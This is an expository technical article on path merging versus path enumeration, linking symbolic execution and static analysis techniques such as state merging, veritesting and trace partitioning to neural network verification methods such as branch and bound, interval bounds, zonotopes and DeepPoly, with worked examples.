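# Path merging versus path enumeration in neural network verification

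## Program paths, activation patterns and the ways to handle them

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in some set. Testing cannot prove this, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) state the problem as proving that if an input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For an image classifier, X might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y every output that ranks the right label first. For an aircraft's collision-avoidance network, an example in Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the requirement might be that the aircraft turns right whenever an intruder approaches from the left.

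The main difficulty in verifying neural networks is the number of cases. Many networks consist of simple units that each behave in one of two ways, depending on the input, and the number of combinations doubles with every unit. Ordinary code has the same problem, because every if-statement doubles the number of paths an execution may take. The two basic approaches in program analysis are to go through the paths one at a time (path enumeration) or to describe several together (path merging). Albarghouthi's starting point is that neural networks are programs too, so anyone verifying one faces the same choice.

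### Following a program path by path

Symbolic execution, which dates from the mid-1970s, is the standard way to enumerate paths. The analyser runs the program on symbols that stand for arbitrary inputs. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) describes the analyser's state as the next statement, a symbolic store that maps each variable to an expression over the input symbols, and a path condition, which is the constraint that inputs must satisfy to follow the current path.

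Take a program of one line, with the unknown input X in the variable x:

`if (x < 0) x = 0; else x = 5;`

At the start, the store holds x = X and the path condition is "true", since nothing has restricted the input yet. At the if-statement, the analyser forks the state. One copy continues with the path condition X < 0 and the store x = 0, the other with X ≥ 0 and x = 5. Suppose the program then asserts that x is not 3. For each copy, the analyser checks whether any X satisfies the path condition and breaks the assertion. No such X exists on either path, so the assertion holds for every input.

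In more complex programs, a constraint solver answers that question. This is typically an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. If a violation exists, the solver returns an input that causes it. Baldoni and colleagues give the example of a small function of two integers, a and b, whose assertion fails when a = 2 and b = 0. Each integer has 2^32 possible values, so random testing would be unlikely to find this pair.

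The drawback of path enumeration is the number of paths. A program with n independent two-way branches in sequence has 2^n paths, one for each combination of outcomes, so ten branches give about a thousand paths and thirty give about a billion. This is called path explosion. *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors* (2021) gives a machine learning example, a model with 24 identical blocks that each have two execution paths, for a total of 16 million paths.

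2^n is only an upper bound. When a program tests `a > 0` and then `a > 1`, no input can fail the first test and pass the second, so only three of the four combinations are possible. An analyser can use the solver to check at each branch whether the path condition still has a solution, and drop the path if it does not. This takes solver time early but leaves fewer paths to analyse later. Loops add paths, since every pass through a loop is another branch, and a loop whose exit depends on the input may add paths without limit.

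### Merging two paths, with and without loss

The one-line program has two paths, but after the if-statement both arrive at the same place, and nothing forces the analyser to keep them apart. Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution*, use this very program to show an exact merge. The two path conditions combine into "X < 0 or X ≥ 0", which is always true, and the two values of x combine into one expression:

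x = ite(X < 0, 0, 5)

Here ite(c, p, q) means "if c then p, else q". One state has replaced two and keeps all their information, including which inputs lead to which value.

Merging leaves fewer states, but the merged formulas are harder to solve because each if-then-else contains an implicit disjunction. The analyser may also need more solver calls. When x was a plain number on each path, either 0 or 5, it could decide a later test such as `x > 3` directly, whereas after the merge it has to call the solver. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that the larger expressions and extra calls can outweigh the gain from having fewer states and make the whole analysis slower.

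Lossy merging instead covers both outcomes with a simpler, less precise description, such as the range [0, 5]. Every value x can take lies in that range, so anything the analyser proves about the whole range holds for the program. It can prove x ≤ 5 immediately, without a solver. But the range contains 3, so the assertion that x is not 3 triggers an alarm even though no input produces 3. The range also loses the connection between x and X, because it does not record that x is 0 for negative inputs.

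Classic static analysis routinely merges states in this lossy way and accepts the risk of false alarms. Kuznetsov et al. and Baldoni et al. both point out that symbolic execution rules out such merging because its appeal is that it raises no false alarms.

### A ReLU is a two-branch program

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, using fixed weights, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result z. Without activation functions, the whole network would be one affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

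Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that this definition is already an if-statement:

`if (z > 0) return z; else return 0;`

A ReLU network therefore translates into an ordinary program with one such branch per neuron. Each path through that program sets every ReLU to either active (the sum passes through) or inactive (the output is zero), and this assignment is an activation pattern.

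Once the pattern is fixed, an active ReLU copies an affine expression, an inactive one replaces it with zero, and the next layer combines the results into new affine expressions. So on each path the symbolic store holds affine functions of the input, and the path condition is a list of linear inequalities, one per ReLU.

*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) carries this out for a tiny network whose first layer computes x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. The symbolic run follows the path of the input (1, 0). The first ReLU is active, which adds x1 − x2 ≥ 0 to the path condition. The second is inactive, so its row in the coefficient matrix becomes zero and the condition tightens to x1 − x2 > 0. The example also shows why a network can have fewer activation patterns than its number of neurons suggests. The two sums are always opposite numbers,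 so away from the line x1 = x2 exactly one ReLU is active, and only two of the four conceivable patterns occur.

Gopinath and colleagues used their translation to look for small changes that fool a digit classifier with 784 input pixels. Their tool, DeepCheck, runs the program on one image and records the path. It then makes one pixel symbolic, keeps the other 783 fixed, and uses the solver to look for a pixel value that preserves the activation pattern but changes the label. For one image of a 3, it found a pixel which, when turned black, makes the network classify the image as an 8. Ranking the pixels by their coefficients in the affine expression also helped the search, placing the vulnerable pixel 21st, whereas a scan from the top-left corner reached it on the 346th attempt. Any change found this way is a genuine violation, but a failed search proves little because it covers only one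 activation pattern, and another may contain the bad input.

Translating a network into a program helps show the structure of the verification problem, but the problem remains large. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verifiers for ordinary software struggle with neural network code, sometimes return wrong results, and scale significantly worse than specialised verifiers that assume infinitely precise arithmetic.

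Networks are also easier to analyze than other programs in some respects. A feed-forward network has no loops, so the number of paths is finite and known in advance. The two branches of a ReLU both give zero at z = 0, whereas the one-line program jumps from 0 to 5. The correspondence covers only activation functions made of straight pieces, including the maximum of two numbers, which Liu and colleagues rewrite as ReLU(x − y) + y. A smooth curve such as the sigmoid has no finite list of affine pieces to enumerate.

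### A network with four patterns

A network small enough to check by hand makes the options easier to compare. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and computes

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,
- a1 = ReLU(z1) and a2 = ReLU(z2),
- y = a1 + a2.

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5 for every input in the square. With two ReLUs there are at most four activation patterns, and here all four occur. The two diagonals of the square cut it into four triangles, one for each pattern.

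| ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | Path condition | y on this region | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, which the network reaches everywhere on the edge x1 = 1, so the property holds by a margin of 0.5. The regions overlap on the diagonals, but this doesn't affect the maximum because a ReLU's two branches give the same output there.

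The number of activation patterns to check depends on the input set as well as the network. Over the full square, z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2, so either ReLU can be active or inactive. For inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, z1 and z2 both stay between 0.25 and 1.25. Both ReLUs are then always active, y equals 2·x1, and there is only one case to check.

Verifiers first compute a guaranteed range for the sum entering each ReLU. If the range lies wholly on one side of zero, the neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace its ReLU with the identity or with zero. If zero is in the interior of the range, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier must consider both phases. *Learning to Split* (2025) puts the number of patterns for N ReLUs at up to 2^N, but only the unstable ones contribute. A network with ten thousand ReLUs, twenty of them unstable, therefore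 has at most about a million patterns, which is still many but manageable. If the verifier overestimates a range, it may count a neuron as unstable even though no input flips it, and then handle cases that cannot occur.

### Three options and what each one costs

Liu and colleagues have a picture that shows enumeration and lossy merging side by side for a layer with two ReLUs. It plots z1 along the horizontal axis and z2 along the vertical one, so that the four quadrants of the plane are the four activation patterns. In the example network, the square of inputs turns into a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The ReLUs treat each quadrant differently:

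- Where both sums are positive, nothing changes, and a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) survives.
- Where only z1 is positive, the quadrant's share of the diamond collapses onto the horizontal axis, as the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0).
- Where only z2 is positive, it collapses onto the vertical axis, as the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2).
- Where both sums are negative, everything lands on the origin.

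A diagonal matrix P represents a pattern, with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The points z in the pattern satisfy (I − 2P)z ≤ 0, where I is the identity matrix, and the layer maps them to Pz. For example, if ReLU 1 is active and ReLU 2 is inactive, the inequality gives −z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, and Pz is (z1, 0).

Exact reachability, the enumeration method in the picture, keeps all four pieces and passes each one separately to the next layer, so it loses no precision. But a layer with k ReLUs can turn one set into 2^k sets, and the next layer may split each of those again, so the number of sets can grow exponentially with depth. The verifier can discard empty pieces and process the rest in parallel, since they are independent. Liu and colleagues still judge the method inefficient for large networks.

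Split-and-join, the merging method, also cuts the diamond into quadrants and pushes each piece through its own branch. It then covers all the results with a single shape and passes only that shape to the next layer, so the number of sets never grows. The precision lost depends on which shapes the verifier allows. If it allows only boxes, the smallest cover is the square from 0 to 2 in both a1 and a2, which includes the corner (2, 2), where y would be 4. If it allows arbitrary polygons, it can return the triangle itself and lose nothing in this example, but polytopes, their higher-dimensional equivalents, take a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions. AI2, the verifier that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate the method, originally used zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes between boxes and general polytopes in both precision and computation.

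Exact merging does not compute sets at all. It hands the solver the network as a single formula and asks whether some x1 and x2 in the square satisfy

ite(z1 > 0, z1, 0) + ite(z2 > 0, z2, 0) > 2.5.

An optimisation solver can handle the same question when the if-then-else for each unstable ReLU becomes a variable that must be 0 or 1. No such input exists, which proves the property.

So a person with a network and a property can pay in one of three ways.

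**Enumeration** solves a separate problem for each case. The example has four cases, and each is an easy linear problem of maximising an affine function over a triangle. The maximum is 2 in three cases and 0 in the fourth, which completes the proof. With thirty unstable neurons, there may be over a billion such problems.

**Exact merging** produces one query regardless of the number of activation patterns, but in the worst case the solver may have to work through a great many combinations of them to answer it. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes exact encodings as having severe scalability problems and being unable to handle large networks.

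**Lossy merging** loses precision. With boxes, the verifier can prove only that y ≤ 4, which does not establish y ≤ 2.5. The proof fails because the box includes the point a1 = a2 = 2, which would need z1 = z2 = 2 and so x1 = 2, outside the permitted square. This point is a spurious counterexample, meaning that it exists in the simplified problem but not in the network. The same box would be enough to prove y ≤ 4.5, so whether the lost precision matters depends on the margin by which the property holds.

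These drawbacks correspond to the literature's distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A sound verifier is complete if it also never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that doesn't exist. Enumeration and exact merging can be both sound and complete, given exact arithmetic and enough time. Lossy merging on its own is sound but incomplete. Albarghouthi divides the field in the same way, into constraint-based (complete) and abstraction-based (approximate) methods.

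According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers combine lossy bounds with case splitting, an approach known as branch and bound. The verifier first treats all patterns together. If the resulting bound is too weak to prove the property, it picks one unstable ReLU, splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive, and bounds each again. It continues until it has proved every case or found a real violation. In program terms, it merges paths by default and separates them only where merging loses too much precision.

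The yearly competition for these tools gives some evidence that the combination works. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first. Its core is branch and bound with fast lossy bounds computed on graphics processors. The organisers ran every tool on machines of equal cost, so the ranking compares whole packages fairly, but it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the engineering. For smaller networks, the α,β-CROWN team adds an exact formulation with 0-or-1 variables and tightens it with lossy bounds on the intermediate layers.

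## When symbolic execution gains from merging paths

The choice between merging and enumerating paths arose in program analysis long before neural network verification, and researchers have compared the two on large collections of real programs. Merging sometimes lets an analyser cover far more paths in the same time, but it can also be slower than exploring them one by one. Whether it helps depends mostly on what the program does after the paths meet.

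### From full separation to full merging

Kuznetsov and colleagues describe the whole range of precise analyses with one generic algorithm. It keeps a list of states, takes one, executes its next instruction and adds the resulting states to the list. If the list already holds a similar state at the same program location, the algorithm merges the two. Analyses differ mainly in the order in which they take states from the list and in their test for similarity.

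An analysis that never treats two states as similar enumerates paths. KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution engine for test generation, works this way. It can explore states in any order, so a search strategy can steer it towards code that no test has reached yet. If the analysis instead treats all states at the same location as similar, and explores every path into a join before continuing past it, it produces one formula for the whole program. Bounded model checkers such as CBMC do this after unrolling each loop up to a fixed number of iterations.

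Separate and merged states describe the same executions, but merging moves the "or" between paths inside the formula, which can save a lot of space. Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*, note that a loop-free program of n statements needs a formula whose size grows only with n². The solver may still have to explore exponentially many paths internally, so exact merging helps only if the solver handles them better than the analyser would.

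Function summaries lie between enumerating every path and merging them all. The analyser explores a function once, merges all its paths at the exit and reuses the result at every call. Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that this saves less work than expected, because the function's branch conditions reappear in the summary's if-then-else expressions and make later queries harder.

### Why merging can slow an analysis

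An exact merge can add more solving time, through harder formulas and extra solver calls, than it saves. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an early experiment by Hansen, Schachte and Søndergaard (2009), who made a symbolic execution tool merge all states that reached the same program location. Total solving time rose on two of their three test programs. Three programs are too few to show how often merging increases solving time, but they are enough to show that it isn't a safe default.

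A simplified version of the Unix tool `echo` shows both good and bad merges in a few lines. It prints its arguments, followed by a line break unless the first argument is `-n`:

1. Set r to 1 and arg to 1.
2. If argument 1 is `-n`, set r to 0 and arg to 2.
3. While arg is less than argc (the number of arguments plus one), print argument number arg character by character, then add 1 to arg.
4. If r is 1, print a line break.

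Kuznetsov and colleagues count L^N + L^(N−1) feasible paths for N arguments of up to L characters. With three arguments of up to ten characters, there are 1,100 paths.

Suppose the analyser merges the two states right after step 2. The variable arg, which was 1 on one path and 2 on the other, becomes ite(C, 2, 1), where C is the condition that the first argument is `-n`. The analyser could evaluate the loop test by plain arithmetic before the merge, but now it needs the solver. Worse, arg selects which argument to print, so the solver must also reason about a memory access at an unknown position each time the program reads a character. In the experiments, exploring the whole program took significantly longer with this merge than without it.

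The printing loop in step 3, by contrast, can stop after any number of characters, so each argument multiplies the number of states by L. These states differ only in a character counter that the program never uses again, so merging them makes no later query harder and brings the number of states after the loop back down to two.

The variable r is an intermediate case. The program tests it once, at the end, so merging two states that differ only in r makes one query harder but avoids a second run through the printing loop.

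### Estimating the cost of a merge in advance

Query count estimation, the method that Kuznetsov and colleagues propose, turns this reasoning into a calculation. Ideally, the analyser would merge two states whenever solving everything after the merge takes less time than solving everything after each state separately. Nobody can compute those times without doing the work, so the method counts queries instead. It assumes that an ordinary query costs one unit and that a query into which the merge introduces an if-then-else costs ζ units, with ζ greater than 1. Three counts then describe what happens after the merge point:

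- Qt is the number of queries that each state would cause if the analyser kept them separate. The method assumes that this number is the same for both.
- Qite is the number of those queries that would contain a new if-then-else after the merge.
- Qadd is the number of extra queries that arise because a variable had different concrete values in the two states and is now symbolic.

Keeping the states apart costs 2·Qt. Merging them costs (Qt − Qite) + ζ·Qite + Qadd. The merge is worthwhile if the second number is smaller, which simplifies to

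(ζ − 1)·Qite + Qadd < Qt.

If the states are identical, the left side is zero and merging halves the remaining work. Repeated merges can therefore save an exponential amount.

The prototype drops the Qite term and uses only Qadd. Before the analysis starts, it uses the program's control flow to estimate, for each location and variable, how many later branches depend on that variable, weighting each branch by the chance of reaching it. A variable is "hot" at a location if its Qadd exceeds a fixed fraction α of Qt. Two states may merge only if every hot variable has the same value in both or is already symbolic in at least one.

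For `echo`, Kuznetsov and colleagues assume that each side of a branch is feasible with probability 0.6 and that loops run at most once. Counting from the start of the printing loop:

- The outer loop test depends on arg and always runs, which adds 1. The test for the end of an argument also depends on arg and runs with probability 0.6. So Qadd for arg is 1.6.
- Only the final test depends on r. Execution can reach it by skipping the loop (0.6), by finding an empty argument (0.36) or by printing a character (0.36). So Qadd for r is 1.32.
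- All three tests together give Qt = 1 + 0.6 + 1.32 = 2.92.

With α = 0.5 the threshold is 1.46, so arg is hot and r is not. The analyser therefore must not merge states with different concrete values of arg, but it may merge states that differ in r. This agrees with the analysis by hand.

The margins are narrow here, and α = 0.5 is only an illustration. For their experiments, Kuznetsov and colleagues tuned the parameters on four programs and chose α = 10^−12 and a branch probability of 0.8. This α is less strict than it looks, because with that probability the estimate of Qt can grow by a factor of 1.6 with every branch. At that rate it exceeds 10^12 after about sixty branches, and a variable that matters only for one early test is no longer hot. A bad estimate can slow the analysis but can't make it wrong, because the merge itself is exact.

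### Merging without dictating the order of exploration

To merge as much as possible, an analyser has to explore every path into a join before it moves on, which interferes with a search for bugs. Kuznetsov and colleagues give the example of a network program that logs either a packet's name alone or the name and a hash of the whole packet. The path without the hash is short. But if the analyser has to merge after the if-statement, it can't test the packet-handling code that follows until it has explored every path through the hash computation.

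Dynamic state merging avoids this by leaving the order to the usual search strategy and overriding it only briefly. The analyser records what each state looked like over its last few steps. If state A now resembles state B as it was a few steps ago, A will probably still resemble B when it reaches the same point in the program. The analyser then runs A ahead of the other states until it catches up with B, and merges the two. If A takes a different branch on the way, the analyser abandons the attempt. In the experiments, the analyser looked back eight basic blocks (stretches of code without branches), and 69% of the states it ran ahead were merged.

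Kuznetsov and colleagues built both techniques into KLEE and compared the result with plain KLEE on GNU Coreutils, a collection of Unix command-line tools with about 72,000 lines of code. Each version got one hour per tool, with inputs large enough to keep it running for the full hour. The merging version explored up to 11 orders of magnitude more paths, but on 14 tools it explored fewer. The comparison leaves out five tools on which it crashed.

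The path counts are estimates, since counting the feasible paths inside a merged state exactly would take as long as exploring them one by one. When states merge, the prototype adds their path counts. This overcounts, because both sides of a later branch inherit the full number. Kuznetsov and colleagues corrected for this with a formula fitted on one-hour runs with exact counting. For runs far beyond that range, the corrected number is an extrapolation, so the largest ratios are rough.

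Time to completion is a more direct measure. Given two hours to explore all paths for a fixed input size, plain KLEE ran out of time in most cases that the merging version finished. The advantage grew with input size, although one tool, `basename`, gained nothing. Merging covered more paths but not more code. With a search strategy that aims at new code, dynamic merging reached about the same statement coverage as plain KLEE, and merging in a fixed order reached less.

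The results for individual tools fit the cost model. `sleep` reads a list of numbers, adds them up and checks the total. Merging the states after each number makes the total a complicated expression and slows the final check, but this slowdown is small compared with the time saved by avoiding an exponential number of paths. Where the prototype did worse than KLEE, many later queries contained if-then-else expressions or disjunctive path conditions. The missing Qite term would have estimated the extra solving time caused by the if-then-else expressions.

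### Alternating between single paths and merged regions

Veritesting, by Avgerinos and colleagues, chooses where to merge paths based on the kind of code ahead rather than on estimated query counts. The analyser follows single paths by default. When it reaches a branch that depends on the input, it examines the control flow up to the next system call, function boundary or instruction it can't interpret. It unrolls the loops in that region, encodes all paths through it in one formula, and continues path by path from the exits. This limits merging to code that translates easily into logic, and the analyser can execute system calls concretely instead of modelling them.

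A seven-line program shows how much merging can help. It counts how often the letter B occurs in a string of 100 characters and fails if the count is exactly 75. The program has 2^100 paths. Veritesting found the failure in 47 seconds, while four other symbolic execution tools, including one that merges states with the method of Kuznetsov and colleagues, did not find it within an hour.

Avgerinos and colleagues tested the technique on 1,023 programs from a standard Debian Linux installation for 30 minutes each and on 86 Coreutils programs for an hour each.

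| Measure | Path by path | With veritesting |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in the 1,023 programs | 76 | 148 |
| Code coverage, 1,023 programs | 34.71% | 40.02% |
| Code coverage, Coreutils | 63.62% | 75.27% |
| New paths per analysed path, 1,023 programs | 13 | 4.6 |
| Share of time in the solver, 1,023 programs | 19% | 63% |
| Path analyses that timed out, 1,023 programs | 1.2% | 6.4% |

The last two rows show that with merging, the analyser spends less time re-executing similar paths but more time waiting for the solver. This helped on average, but not for every program. Coverage rose on 446 of the 1,023 programs and fell on 206. Among the programs where veritesting made a clear difference, the solver took 30% of the time in those that gained the most and 73% in those that did worst. On three Coreutils programs where coverage fell, it took over 90%. Veritesting also missed 13 of the 76 bugs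 that the path-by-path analysis found, so it doesn't simply replace enumeration.

Merged formulas repeat the same parts many times, so how merging compares with enumeration also depends on how well the tool handles large expressions. MergePoint, the tool that implements veritesting, stores each subexpression only once. In five-minute runs without this sharing, veritesting covered less code than path-by-path analysis (24.24% against 26.82%). With sharing, it covered slightly more (29.64% against 28.98%).

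### Shorter formulas for regular paths

Even exact merges can produce formulas of different sizes. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (Trabish, Rinetzky and colleagues, 2023) studies a function that counts how many characters at the start of a text belong to a given set. If the set contains only the letter a and the text has at most m characters, the loop produces a number of states proportional to m. An ordinary merge lists them all, so the merged formula grows at least linearly with m. If the program passes the result to a second call of the same function and the symbolic executor merges again, the formula grows at least quadratically.

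The listed cases look alike, though. For texts of at most three characters, three of the paths end at a character other than a, after zero, one or two a's. Trabish and colleagues describe all three with one new variable k. The merged path condition requires that k is between 0 and 2, that the first k characters are all a, and that they are followed by a character other than a. The "for all" over the first k characters replaces the list of cases, and the function's return value becomes k instead of a nested if-then-else.

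The analyser finds such groups automatically by numbering branch conditions in a way that ignores constants, so "the first character is a" and "the second character is a" get the same number. Each path becomes a sequence of these numbers, and the analyser groups paths that differ only in how many times a middle part repeats. If it can't construct a common formula for a group, it uses an ordinary merge instead.

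General-purpose solvers are often slower on quantified formulas than on the longer versions without quantifiers. Trabish and colleagues therefore wrote a special solving procedure, and report that using it with quantified formulas can bring significant gains over both ordinary merging and plain symbolic execution on real programs. The method helps only if the paths have a regular structure, as in loops over text.

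### Giving up exactness selectively

Symbolic execution normally rules out lossy merging, but an analyser can apply it to individual variables using an abstract domain, such as intervals. The descriptions in such a domain form a lattice, meaning that they are ordered by precision and that for any two there is one that covers both. In the earlier program that sets x to 0 or 5, lattice-based merging replaces x with a fresh symbol v and adds 0 ≤ v ≤ 5 to the path condition. Variables with the same value on both paths keep their exact expressions, so only x loses precision. Later queries contain two simple inequalities instead of an if-then-else, but the analyser has to confirm each alarm by running the program on the reported input.

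Some tools accept this loss and repair it when necessary. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, the checker Calysto first represents the effect of a function by unconstrained variables, then substitutes precise summaries if this causes a false alarm. They also note that a similar scheme for bounded model checking saves time only when verification succeeds, because it returns to the full function body whenever it finds a violation.

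How much precision a merge loses depends on the abstract domain. Rival and Mauborgne, in *The Trace Partitioning Abstract Domain*, use a program that sets a variable sgn to −1 if x is negative and to 1 otherwise, and then divides x by sgn. The smallest interval that covers both values is [−1, 1], which contains 0, so an interval analysis warns of a division by zero that can't happen. A domain that also records remainders would avoid the false alarm, since −1 and 1 are both odd.

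Rival and Mauborgne postpone the merge through trace partitioning, which keeps executions apart according to their history, for example by which branch they took, how many times they went through a loop, or which value a variable had at some point. In the sgn program, the analyser keeps two intervals, [−1, −1] and [1, 1], performs the division for each, and then merges the results. It still uses ordinary interval analysis for each case.

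Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical C programs, uses this technique. Before the analysis, it marks places where separate histories are likely to help, such as an if-statement whose outcome affects a later one, and places where it should merge them again. On the larger programs it partitions 10% to 20% of the if-statements and almost all inner loops. Rival and Mauborgne compared runs with and without partitioning on embedded control software:

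| Lines of code | Alarms without partitioning | Alarms with | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 (older family) | 750 | 0 | 1,614 s | 2,818 s |
| 70,000 (newer family) | 443 | 0 | 921 s | 1,064 s |
| 226,000 | 5,402 | 0 | 37,274 s | 17,035 s |
| 400,000 | 7,524 | 0 | 34,147 s | 36,480 s |

A sound analyser that raises no alarms has proved the program free of the errors it checks for, so every alarm in the runs without partitioning was false. Partitioning raised memory use by less than a quarter on these programs, and on one of them it cut the analysis time by more than half. Rival and Mauborgne explain that imprecise ranges take longer to stabilise and force the analyser to examine branches that a precise analysis would exclude. Partitioning made no difference to the alarms on two small programs. When the analyser kept all paths separate, it couldn't finish even one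 iteration of the programs' main loop.

Astrée chooses partitions using hand-written rules for the kind of software it targets. *Trace Partitioning as an Optimization Problem* (Babu M, Lemerre and colleagues, 2024) replaces such rules with a search for how many steps the analyser should delay the merge at each point where paths join. The search starts with no delays, increases them at a few joins at a time and repeats the affected part of the analysis. It keeps a change only if the result becomes more precise at the assertion in question, and then removes any delays that are no longer needed.

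They tested this on 1,126 benchmark programs with 2,924 properties to prove, using intervals and a one-hour limit. Without delays, the analysis proved 241 properties. Delaying every merge up to the allowed maximum raised this only to 273, because the number of paths exploded. Increasing all delays uniformly, step by step, proved 582. The selective search proved the most, 732, which is only a quarter of the properties but more than two and a half times as many as full splitting. It often needed few partitions. In one group of programs, successful proofs delayed an average of 2 of 57 merges. Searching for partitions for one property at a time worked better than trying to prove several properties together, since different properties need different partitions.

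Keeping paths apart can even make the result less precise. In an example from Babu M and colleagues, x is 1 or 60, the program continues only if x is at most 40, and a loop may then set x to 40. If the analyser merges early, it computes the range 1 to 40, which the loop doesn't change. If it keeps the cases apart, it enters the loop with x = 1, the upper limit grows, and the analyser extrapolates it to infinity, as interval analyses do to make loops terminate. Babu M and colleagues avoid this by intersecting each new result with the previous one, which is sound because both ranges contain all possible values. Feed-forward networks have no loops, so their analysis doesn't need this extrapolation.

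### When to merge

These studies support merging paths only where the difference between them matters little later on. For exact merging, the difference matters if many later queries depend on it, as they do on `arg` in `echo`. For lossy merging, it matters if the proof depends on it, as it does on the sign of `sgn` until the division.

The example network with two inputs and two ReLUs shows how the rule applies to neural networks. Written as a program, it consists of an if-statement for each ReLU followed by the assertion y ≤ 2.5. After the first if-statement, a1 equals x1 + x2 on one path and 0 on the other. The second if-statement tests z2 = x1 − x2, which doesn't involve a1. Both of its branches are feasible, and each ends in a check of the assertion, which involves a1. Each state would therefore cause three queries, two of which would contain a new if-then-else after a merge. This gives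 Qt = 3, Qite = 2 and Qadd = 0, and the criterion becomes 2(ζ − 1) < 3. Merging is worthwhile if a query with the if-then-else takes less than 2.5 times as long to solve as one without.

In a deeper network, the output of a ReLU usually enters every sum in the next layer and so affects all later layers. Qite then approaches Qt, and the limit on ζ falls towards 2, while each further merge adds another if-then-else and makes the queries slower to solve. The prototype's simplified rule does not account for this and would merge after every ReLU, because the active branch always returns a symbolic value. In such a network, the difference between a neuron's two phases matters little only if its outgoing weights are small or its possible outputs stay close to zero.

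## Bounding a network with all activation patterns merged

The first thing to run on a new verification problem is a single pass that merges the two phases of every ReLU and so covers all activation patterns at once. If the guaranteed output bound it produces is tight enough, the proof is finished without examining individual patterns. In the example network, where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, the property is y ≤ 2.5 and the true maximum is 2, so any method that returns an upper bound between 2 and 2.5 succeeds.

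### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower bound l and an upper bound u. To bound a weighted sum from above, it combines each positive weight with the upper bound of its input and each negative weight with the lower bound. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, write this with midpoints and half-widths. If the inputs v of a layer z = Wv + b lie between l and u, then

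W(l + u)/2 − |W|(u − l)/2 + b ≤ z ≤ W(l + u)/2 + |W|(u − l)/2 + b,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2, and box analysis gives y the range 0 to 4, which was too wide to prove y ≤ 2.5.

Interval arithmetic loses some precision even without ReLUs. The sum z1 + z2 equals 2·x1 and stays between −2 and 2, but adding the two intervals gives −4 to 4. The intervals don't record that z1 and z2 depend on the same inputs, just as the range [0, 5] in the one-line program didn't record how x depended on X.

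### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes every neuron by an expression c + α1·ε1 + α2·ε2 + …, in which the noise symbols ε1, ε2 and so on each range from −1 to 1. The same symbol can appear in the expressions of several neurons, which preserves their dependence on shared inputs, so affine layers lose no precision. In the example, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2. Their sum is 2·ε1, which has the correct range.

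An unstable ReLU does lose precision, because no such expression matches a function with a bend. DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. For a neuron with range [l, u], it sets

a = λz + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The new noise symbol covers the distance between the lines. Singh and colleagues prove that, among zonotope approximations that treat each ReLU separately, this zonotope has the smallest area in the plane of z and a.

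For the example neurons, λ and μ are both 0.5. This gives a1 = 0.5·z1 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε3 and a2 = 0.5·z2 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε4, and adding them gives

y = 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4,

which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound has improved from 4 to 3, but the lower bound has fallen from 0 to −1, because the lower of the two parallel lines passes below zero where a ReLU never goes.

DeepZ handles fairly large networks this way. On a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden units, it reached a verified robustness of 97% over 100 test images when each pixel could change by 0.1, taking 133 seconds per image on average. The network was trained to optimise such bounds directly, so an ordinary network of this size would be much harder to verify.

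### Linear bounds carried back to the input

DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) describe in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, gives each neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound, and the two need not be parallel. Baader and colleagues note that CROWN, a method from 2018, is mathematically identical. For an unstable neuron with range [l, u], the bounds are

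αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

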